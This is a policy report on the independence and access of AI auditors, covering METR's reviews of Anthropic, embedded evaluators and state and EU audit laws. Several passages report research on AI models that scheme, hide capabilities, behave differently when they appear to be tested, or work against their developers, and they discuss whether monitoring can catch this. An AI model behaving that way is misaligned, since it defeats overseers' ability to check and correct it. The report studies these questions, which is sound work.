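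Setting the standard, testing, certifying and insuring are separate jobs, and the conflict of interest is greatest when one firm does several of them. A firm that writes the standard and sells certificates can attract customers by making the standard easier. If it also sells insurance, future claims may discourage this, but only if they outweigh the extra sales. Customers therefore need to know who does each job and who pays for it. There isn't yet any evidence on whether the joint offering finds more problems than a SOC 2 examination alone.

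### The problems that nobody counts

Surveys of AI auditing describe how auditors work but include very little about what auditors miss. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an early survey published in 2022, Costanza-Chock and co-authors listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithm audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They found that most auditors didn't publish their results or methods, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. The survey predates both New York's audits and the AI certificates now on sale, so it is a poor guide to today's market. But confidentiality still prevents outsiders from checking most commercial audits.

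*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. These audits matter because a system can fail even if each part works well by itself. For example, a hospital might use one AI model to summarise patients' records and another to predict the patients' risk from the summaries. Both could do well in separate tests, but the summaries might leave out a detail that the second model needs.

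Most of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed had no external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Developers were involved in 46.6%, often because they had the necessary access and knowledge. Their involvement is further evidence that expertise and independence are hard to find in the same people. Fewer than 5% of the audits referred to an established standard or certification. But about two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, and the search relied mainly on academic databases and ended in 2024. The review is therefore better evidence about research on AI audits than about the firms now selling them.

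Kim and colleagues tested a method for assessing AI systems on two real systems. One labelled business documents for a large company, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing support. The method includes interviews with everyone from managers to users, a rubric for comparing the system with good practice, and a report with recommendations. Using it, they found problems specific to each system. Six experts also gave feedback on the method.

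Kim and colleagues want assessors to return throughout a system's development and help improve it. Assurance could then easily turn into advice, with assessors judging the results of their own recommendations. Kim and colleagues also define a third party as someone outside the team that builds and runs the system. Taken literally, this would let a company have another of its departments do the assessment, as some New York employers did.

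The trial can't show what share of the problems the method found, because nobody knew how many there were. Similarly, the New York studies found errors in the audits, but the researchers couldn't tell how much bias the auditors had missed, because they didn't have the hiring tools or the applicants' records. The studies also didn't compare auditors that sell advice to their clients with auditors that don't. None of this evidence can therefore provide realistic values for the earlier worked example's d and r, the chances of finding and reporting a problem.

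Researchers could estimate d by planting ten known flaws in a test system, hiring several audit firms to examine it and counting how many flaws each firm found. To estimate r, they would also need the auditors' working papers, to see whether a firm had found a flaw but left it out of its report. New York could run a cheaper test by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of audits with the original applicant data, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution measurements in Gujarat.

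## Outside evaluators of the leading AI developers in practice

Most of the best-known evaluators of frontier developers are nonprofits or government institutes, so consulting fees aren't the main threat to their independence. But the developer usually decides what they can see and has some say over what they publish, and many of their staff have friends or former colleagues at the companies they examine. The best record of how this works is a series of reviews of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by the nonprofit METR.

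### Who the evaluators are and who supports them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI models can work by themselves and reviews developers' own risk assessments. According to Curi, METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it does accept free use of their models for research. In a blog post hostile to METR, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that this free use is worth millions of dollars and makes METR less independent.

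The objection has some merit, depending on what METR uses the models for. An evaluator shouldn't have to pay to test a developer's model, just as a financial auditor doesn't pay to see its client's books. But free use for unrelated research is a subsidy, which METR would need other money to replace if the developer withdrew it.

Gyges also traces some of METR's donations to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research organisation. Coefficient Giving paid for that programme. It is a large funder of AI safety work, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, these donors aren't much like a paying client. They gain if Anthropic does well, but they also fund work on AI risk, so they may not want a lenient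 review.

METR also advises developers on their safety policies, and it listed this work among the projects it hoped to continue in 2026 (METR, 2025). If METR later had to judge whether a policy it helped write was good enough, it would be reviewing its own work, even if it had given the advice for free.

Other evaluators focus on particular risks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer wouldn't accept. SecureBio works on biological risks. Transluce, a nonprofit led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave, including how they treat different users.

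Anthropic has also hired Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in frontier models and shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can meet the last condition because of its size. It earns a lot from helping companies adopt AI, and even a large contract involving Anthropic's products would be a small part of its income. But size alone is little reassurance, since Arthur Andersen was also large and didn't stay independent of Enron.

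Governments also run evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union to develop shared methods. Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need developers' fees, though they can face political pressure. Some have published advice on good practice. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its Canadian counterpart argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold details that could help people make weapons or get around a model's safeguards.

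### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In the August 2026 edition, the company rated the risk of a model tampering with an organisation's systems, when it has access to them, as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent security incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

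One section deals with misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably aren't hiding strong capabilities, and that training is very unlikely to have given them severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It also argues that if a model is misaligned only in certain situations, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

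Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these arguments for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They trusted the alignment training and safeguards much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

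The reviewers' reasons matter more than their agreement with the headline rating. A model's lack of ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic had already built one more capable than its best public model. If good safeguards had kept the risk low, outsiders could expect at least some of that protection to last.

Anthropic's internal report also contained examples that the public version left out. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

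The review shows that an expert can learn a lot from a developer's documents, but Jurkovic and colleagues could judge only the evidence that Anthropic had collected. They couldn't search its systems for evidence that it had overlooked or left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledged this limit of document review in a 2025 paper on outside assessments. Documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, so reading them reveals little about how the safeguards perform under stress.

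An evaluator's skill can't make up for missing access. Suppose a set of documents could reveal only half of the problems that exist. An evaluator that spots 80% of those finds 40% of all the problems, which is barely better than the generalist in the earlier worked example.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change its conclusions. The veto still makes it hard to generalize from published reviews, because a developer could block its worst ones and outsiders might never learn that they existed.

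### What more access revealed

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May of that year. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

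In November, METR reviewed the corresponding section of the August report with much better access. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its private report and a lot of other non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. However, Anthropic said its models hadn't crossed the company's early warning threshold, and METR thought they might already have.

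The threshold was twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

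METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two". It hadn't found an arithmetical error, since nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic said publicly that it was less confident than before about being under the threshold, but readers couldn't see how close its estimate was.

The company's staff had already found and documented the problem. METR's contribution was to read the private version and tell the public that it differed from the public one. An evaluator with modest technical skills could have done some of that if it had access and the right to publish.

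The October and November reviews suggest that terms of access can matter as much as an evaluator's expertise, though they aren't a fair test of access because they covered different sections of the report. The table shows how quickly the terms have changed. Its last row gives the conditions in an open letter from evaluators and researchers.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | The developer's power over publication |
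|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Can veto the review or redact any of it |
| METR's November review | The private report and extensive other data | Can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did and whether this affected the findings |
| METR staff working inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto, but can redact information in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them |
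| Open letter, September 2026 | What highly privileged employees see | Can redact for a limited time, and only to protect certain critical interests |

METR has used similar terms with several developers at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see the models' step-by-step reasoning to examine the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions. Examining four developers together also helps METR tell whether one company's problems are unusual.

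### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the heads of other developers said they supported the idea. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every frontier developer to have such evaluators, and they set five conditions for embedding them.

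The condition on independence bars a developer from owning or governing the evaluator, and bars any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds. It also bars the evaluator from having "other significant commercial business" with the developer. This rule on other business would disqualify the firm in this report's opening example if its advisory contract was large enough. It could also rule out a big consulting firm that met Anthropic's condition on financial dependence, since a contract can be significant without the firm depending on it.

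The letter doesn't define "significant" or specify how long an evaluator must wait after its other business ends. It also lets a developer pay for the evaluation itself, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator could therefore get all its income from one developer without breaking this part of the condition, although the signatories want evaluators to disclose and reduce any other conflicts of interest.

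The remaining conditions deal mostly with what evaluators can see and say:

- Each developer should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publicise their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings and speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies mustn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would continue after a harsh report.
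- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The protection against retaliation matters to METR even though it charges no fees, because the company could still withdraw the access METR needs for future reviews.

Many of the signatories run or work for evaluators, including Transluce, SecureBio and METR. These signatories know the work well, but they also stand to benefit from rules that would keep consulting firms out of their field. The accounting research gives some support for worrying about future consulting sales, so this interest isn't a reason to reject the rules.

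The signatories cite the AEF-1 standard as an example of written terms on independence, access and transparency. Its first uses included METR's Frontier Risk Report, SecureBio's published principles and a Transluce evaluation concerning mental health. Standard terms save each evaluator from negotiating alone with a much richer company. They also help readers, who can't tell whether evidence was weak or just secret unless the evaluator says whether anything important was withheld. METR, for example, states in its report that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

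### Working inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff now have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. The company compares the team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

The main benefit is that auditors can talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given none. An engineer can explain in ten minutes which monitoring system nobody trusts. But Chiodo worries that auditors who go for drinks with the staff every Friday will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute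 recipe for cultural capture".

The study of supplier factories described earlier provides some evidence for this worry, since inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Those inspectors weren't based at the factories, so the effect could be stronger for embedded evaluators. But METR had worked with Anthropic for at least a year before the November review and still publicly disagreed with the company. That is mildly reassuring, though six people who have shared an office with Anthropic's staff for two years may behave differently from the people who wrote that review.

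Evaluators can gain most of the knowledge that embedding provides without all of the familiarity. Embedded staff could collect the evidence and pass it to colleagues outside the company, who would write the conclusions. METR could also replace the embedded team every year, though it would then have to train new people. It could measure the effect of familiarity by having the embedded and outside teams rate the same evidence separately. If the embedded team consistently gave milder ratings, METR would have a reason to rotate its staff more often.

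A bank can't send its examiners away, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Until a law or a binding contract protects their access, embedded evaluators depend on the developer's permission. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Testing a model from inside the company may also affect its behaviour. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. They tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who uses a company account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. It would therefore make sense to repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

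### The dispute over beliefs and friendships

Fee rules don't cover the ties that have caused the most argument. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out METR staff for their ties to effective altruism. METR investigated an incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

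METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from the audit.

The usual defense of these ties is that AI research has always been a small field, and that people who have worked for frontier developers are well placed to judge their models. This explains why the ties exist and why banning them all would exclude qualified evaluators, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. METR could still keep an investigator off any case that involves the employer of a spouse or close friend, as accounting firms do.

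The critics also worry that evaluators who are friends with a developer's staff may play down its problems, and that those who belong to a movement that fears AI may exaggerate the danger. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality covers only the first error, because it doesn't count false alarms. METR's record at Anthropic doesn't fit either accusation very well. METR criticised the company's evidence three times in 2026, but in the two most recent reviews it also agreed that the risk was low.

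Outsiders could judge these accusations much better if evaluators published more of their evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. In her view, the science is too young for evaluators to simply verify a developer's safety claims, which are often too vague to prove or disprove. Publishing the evidence would also make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

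Publishing the evidence addresses suspicions about evaluators' ideology better than asking about their beliefs, since readers can check an argument without knowing who its author associates with. But this works only for evidence the developer allows to become public. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR published its methods but not its code or prompts. For Anthropic's research speed-up, the most important evidence was in a private report.

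### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum's paper describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, try different methods such as attacking the model's safeguards, or supplement the developer's own team by designing tests for its internal use. The third use creates a self-review threat if the same assessor later has to check the results. The paper treats all three as third-party assessment and doesn't discuss this conflict.

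The Forum stresses that outsiders should complement a company's own safety work, not replace it. It wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need and to prove that they can protect it. That is far less access than the open letter demands or than Anthropic now gives METR. But the paper recommends closer checks when a result is near a threshold, such as when a model's skill at AI research falls just short of a dangerous level. METR later examined a very similar case at Anthropic.

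Developers can reasonably argue that having evaluators work on the developer's own equipment reduces security risk, because secrets don't have to leave the company. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

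The other gap the Forum identifies is evaluators' lack of a sustainable source of income. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that developers pay into a shared fund that the Forum would help start.

### How few evaluators there are

In their January 2026 proposal for frontier audits, Brundage and colleagues estimated that there are a few hundred full-time specialists, which is still the best figure for the whole field. METR has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models. The six who work at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff. Sending six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36, about as many as METR employs.

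A full audit of one developer could take far more than six people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Governments and developers can also announce new audits much faster than anyone can train the auditors. The Forum says that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biology or cybersecurity, and that training more of them will take dedicated programmes.

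People also move between developers, evaluators and funders. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR, several prominent METR staff used to work for Coefficient Giving, and that funder's former chief executive now works at Anthropic. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common such moves are. Someone who comes from a developer brings knowledge that an evaluator would struggle to get otherwise. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it, much like an auditor who hopes to sell a client consulting next year. A rule that covers only current business relationships would not address either incentive.

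## What the law requires of AI auditors

American states have begun to regulate AI auditors, but their laws so far do little to stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, and California will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither state bans auditors outright from consulting for the companies they audit. The European Union bans related consulting for a year before and after an audit, but only under a law on online platforms.

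### Three laws on auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual third-party audits of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, and hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require such an audit. California and New York have similar laws that don't require one.

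California has instead started by regulating auditors. Under the law set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must first register with the state. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The rules would therefore apply to a review like METR's only if it checked compliance with a California law. As of July 2026, no California law required an independent audit of an AI system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a companion bill.

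The EU's Digital Services Act has required very large online platforms and search engines to have yearly independent audits since 2023. The act isn't specific to AI, as the law firm Cooley points out, but it covers the algorithms that determine what people see. Its Article 37 has the most detailed rule on consulting by auditors of the three laws.

| | Illinois | California | EU Digital Services Act |
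|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring experts in frontier safety | The audit team must have the necessary skills between them | Proven expertise in risk management and proven technical competence |
| Financial ties | No financial interest in either direction; no payment that depends on the result | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | No conflicts of interest; no fee that depends on the result |
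| Self-review | No specific rule | Ban on auditing one's own work, with no time limit | Covered by the consulting ban |
| Other consulting for the auditee | No specific rule | Allowed unless it would probably impair independence | Ban on services related to the audited matters for 12 months before and after |
| Movement of staff | No specific rule | 12-month wait for some former employees of the auditee; no job-seeking during the audit | No specific rule in Article 37 |

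Under all three laws, the auditee chooses and pays its auditor, and no public body has to test the auditor's skill first. To register in California, an auditor submits its business details, any accreditations, a short description of its services and its standard procedures. The state's website must make clear that registration isn't an endorsement. But auditors must display their registration number in their advertising, where a customer could easily mistake it for a licence.

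### What counts as a financial interest in Illinois

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The law doesn't define the phrase, so it isn't clear whether a consulting contract counts.

On a narrow reading, a financial interest means something like shares or a loan, as it does in the accountants' code. The Act's next sentence supports this reading by allowing the developer to pay the auditor "for its services". If any income from the developer counted as a financial interest, a paid audit would be illegal.

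On a broad reading, a firm that expects $50 million of advisory work from a developer has an interest in that developer. The Act also requires the audit to be "independent", and that word would add little if shares and loans were the only forbidden ties.

The narrow reading seems more likely, because legislators who want to ban consulting can do it in a sentence, as Congress did for financial auditors in 2002. Illinois legislators had at least one chance to add such a sentence, since the audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, is the same as the one that became law. But a court could decide that a very large contract makes an audit not fully independent.

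Two other parts of the Act might restrict consulting indirectly. One bars a developer from making "any payment" depend on the audit's result, which would cover a consulting contract promised in return for a clean report. It wouldn't cover an auditor's unspoken hope of getting such a contract, the temptation that Causholli and colleagues studied.

Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, the first phrase refers to the standards for auditing company accounts, which require independence. If Illinois meant to bring in the accountants' rules, those rules would limit some consulting. But it would be odd to apply rules about financial statements to a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the Act doesn't specify which standards apply.

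The audit report must describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts of the people who worked on the audit. But if a separate department of the firm earns millions from advising the developer, the firm could argue that nobody on the audit team has a conflict to report, so the report might not disclose that income.

The ban may be too strict in one respect. New York City's rule on hiring tools covers indirect financial interests only if they are material, but the Illinois Act sets no minimum. Taken literally, the Act might stop an accounting firm from auditing Google because the firm owns a few shares in Google's parent company through an investment fund.

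### What the Illinois audits will cover

Illinois requires an auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could meet the skill requirement by using specialist subcontractors. The lead auditor doesn't need any of this expertise, although Chin and Chi's study of Taiwan found that expertise mattered most when the lead auditor had it.

The Act requires the lead auditor to sign the report, which must also list everyone who worked on the audit. If these names become public, researchers might be able to study individual AI auditors, as they have studied individual auditors in Taiwan. This would take many years because the Act covers only a handful of developers.

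The auditor has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act and whether the developer's internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe. Because each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer with a weak framework had complied.

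The law gives auditors better access than many commercial AI auditors get. A developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. However, it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. An auditor that can't keep copies may struggle to defend a finding the developer disputes, or to show an inspector how it reached its conclusion.

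Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley warns that such reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This risk gives developers another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company large enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties that Levi and colleagues describe also fall on developers, so they don't directly penalize auditors for keeping quiet. The audit clause doesn't provide for inspections of the auditors' work, although in accounting, inspection is the measure with the strongest evidence behind it.

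### Own work, other work and former employees in California

California bars a registered auditor from evaluating anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee. The ban has no time limit, so a firm that built a misuse monitor for a developer in 2026 couldn't audit the same monitor in 2036.

For other consulting, California applies a general test. An auditor can't do the audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a relationship. This exception covers only the audit fee, so payment for other work presumably can count.

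But the law doesn't specify how much consulting is too much. Suppose a firm earns $1 million from auditing a company's hiring software and $5 million from advising its marketing department. The firm hasn't reviewed its own work, but it has a lot to lose from a dispute with the client. The archival evidence from accounting doesn't identify a safe level of consulting. The state agency that runs the registry can adopt further rules, which could limit consulting or require auditors to disclose the fees.

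Both states also ask auditors for some advice. A California auditor must describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each problem it finds, and an Illinois report must include any recommendations for improving compliance. If the same auditor returns a year later, it will check the results of its own suggestions. This is a fairly mild form of self-review, and the accountants' code allows recommendations as long as the client's managers make the decisions. The problem gets worse if the auditor also sells the client the work of carrying out its recommendations.

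California's rules on staff are stricter for people joining an auditor than for people leaving one. An engineer who quits a developer's safety team in March 2029 can't help audit that team's work until March 2030. The delay applies only to people who had material responsibility for what the audit covers or took a material part in it, so someone from an unrelated department could start at once.

An auditor can't look for a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit, but can apply as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months. The shorter ban does little to stop an auditor from going easy on a company in the hope of working there. But a year's wait might have discouraged some good people from becoming auditors, because experts in this field often move between developers and evaluators.

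### The exemption for accountants

Most of these California rules don't apply directly to accountants. The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its standards on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's rules, including the state's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct.

The main argument for this exemption is that accountants already have licences that can be revoked, a disciplinary body and detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Most other AI auditors have none of these. A second set of rules could also contradict the existing ones for firms that already combine accounting and AI work.

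California's rule for ordinary AI auditors and the AICPA's code for accounting firms may lead to different results when an auditor has worked on the system it audits. California's rule depends on whether the auditor materially designed or built the system, while the AICPA's code puts more weight on whether the client's managers kept responsibility for the decisions. An accounting firm could draft a developer's safety controls, have the developer's managers approve them, and argue that it can still audit them. An ordinary AI auditor that did the same would probably break California's rule. Whether the accounting firm's argument succeeds will depend on how regulators apply a code written mostly for financial work.

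The exemption also covers the 12-month wait for former employees and any extra professional standards the agency adopts under the same list. If the agency capped consulting fees through that list, the cap wouldn't bind accounting firms that follow their own code, including the Big Four, which have the largest consulting businesses in the market.

Enforcement is also separate for accountants. When the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board knows how to discipline accountants, but it may have little experience judging whether someone tested an AI model properly. An accounting licence is good evidence that a person can follow audit procedures, but not that they can find a flaw in a safety filter.

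In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act bars firms that audit a listed company's accounts from selling that company certain consulting services. The Act doesn't stop a firm that audits only the company's AI from selling it those same services.

### Europe's limits on consulting

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act bars an auditor from auditing a platform if it has sold the platform non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the previous 12 months. The auditor must also commit not to sell such services for 12 months after the audit. No American law on AI auditors directly addresses the hope of future consulting work, as this second condition does. An auditor can still sell the platform unrelated services, such as payroll software, and related ones a year after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

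Platforms published the first of these audits in late 2024, and the Big Four did most of them, so the consulting limits didn't drive the large firms out of the market. This is some evidence that regulators could impose similar limits on AI auditors without losing all the large firms. It doesn't show that the limits made the audits better, because every platform's auditor had to follow them, leaving no comparison group.

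The EU's AI Act sets strict independence rules for notified bodies, the private certifiers that check some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. National authorities assess and designate these bodies. A notified body can't be directly involved in designing, developing or selling high-risk AI systems, and the Act names consulting as an activity that could compromise its independence. But the makers of most high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves, so these rules apply to a small part of the market.

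For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators. They can skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and fail to appoint any. The second exception is understandable when experts are scarce, but it also lets a developer avoid outside evaluation by making a half-hearted search, unless the European Commission checks how hard it looked. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's underlying rules on these models in August 2026.

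### A deadline without a definition

The White House accord has the earliest deadline for hiring an auditor and the least detail about who can do the job. It asks developers to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A committee of independent directors should oversee the whole arrangement and receive the auditors' reports. The accord has no announced means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

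The six companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Their minimum internal standards for controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so they will choose auditors before they have settled what the auditors should check. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. An auditor who starts early could warn a developer that its draft standards are too vague to test. But if the auditor helps write the standards, it will later assess its own work.

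The description of the auditor's job has also changed. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the developer's controls work. In December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A firm that monitors models from day to day is operating a safety control, and someone else would need to audit that control. The wording may be loose, but a developer could hire a firm to do either job and still appear to meet the deadline.

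The directors' committee could help, because it gives the auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose controls it has criticised. Under Sarbanes–Oxley, the equivalent committee also hires the auditor and approves any other services the auditor sells to the company. The accord's committee, as Mascellino describes it, has neither power, though a developer could add them voluntarily.

### Proposals for licensed evaluators

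Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, for discussion in June 2026. Under it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI systems. Large developers would have to hire an IVO every six months.

The Center would write the rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, review the audit results, and suspend IVOs that broke the rules. This is the American proposal closest to how the PCAOB supervises financial auditors. Almost everything would depend on rules the Center hasn't written, including whether an IVO could sell consulting to the developers it audits.

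According to Duball, the draft is unlikely to pass because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. If a similar law did pass, it could replace the Illinois audits. Illinois lets developers comply by following a federal law instead, but only if the state has designated that law as equivalent and it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

Anthropic's own proposal, published the same month, would require developers to hire a qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law passing. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and publish a review, including whether it thought the developer's redactions were justified. The developer generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

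Anthropic's framework is less demanding on independence. It rules out a financial interest in the developer and major conflicts of interest among the individual reviewers. Like the Illinois disclosure rule, this could fail to cover a consulting contract held by another part of the firm. But Anthropic also suggests exploring a licensing system and paying evaluators from public money or a pooled fund, which would make them less dependent on any one developer.

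California's SB 813 would use IVOs differently. In the version the Assembly committee considered in July 2026, a state commission would write two sets of standards. Ordinary registered auditors would check whether a system met the legal minimum, and IVOs would check whether it went well beyond that minimum. Before designating an auditor as an IVO, the state would consider whether the auditor could assess a working system's safety and risks. This review would partly make up for the weakness of the registry, which mostly records what auditors report about themselves. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest.

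### The objection that there is nobody to hire

The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and two other industry associations opposed AB 1405 partly because they considered the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", as they put it in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complicated audits. They said auditors should be certified professionals who face consequences for negligence and whose reports a court or shareholder can measure against a clear standard.

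The committee replied that the main obstacle is the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and what standards they must meet. A law can create such a system, so the associations' complaint also supports passing one.

The errors in New York's published bias audits show what can happen when a government requires audits before it has settled how to do them or who is qualified. But few auditors or standards are likely to appear while nobody has to buy an audit. The Illinois deadline falls about 18 months after the signing of the Act, which is enough time to train some auditors but probably not to agree on mature standards.

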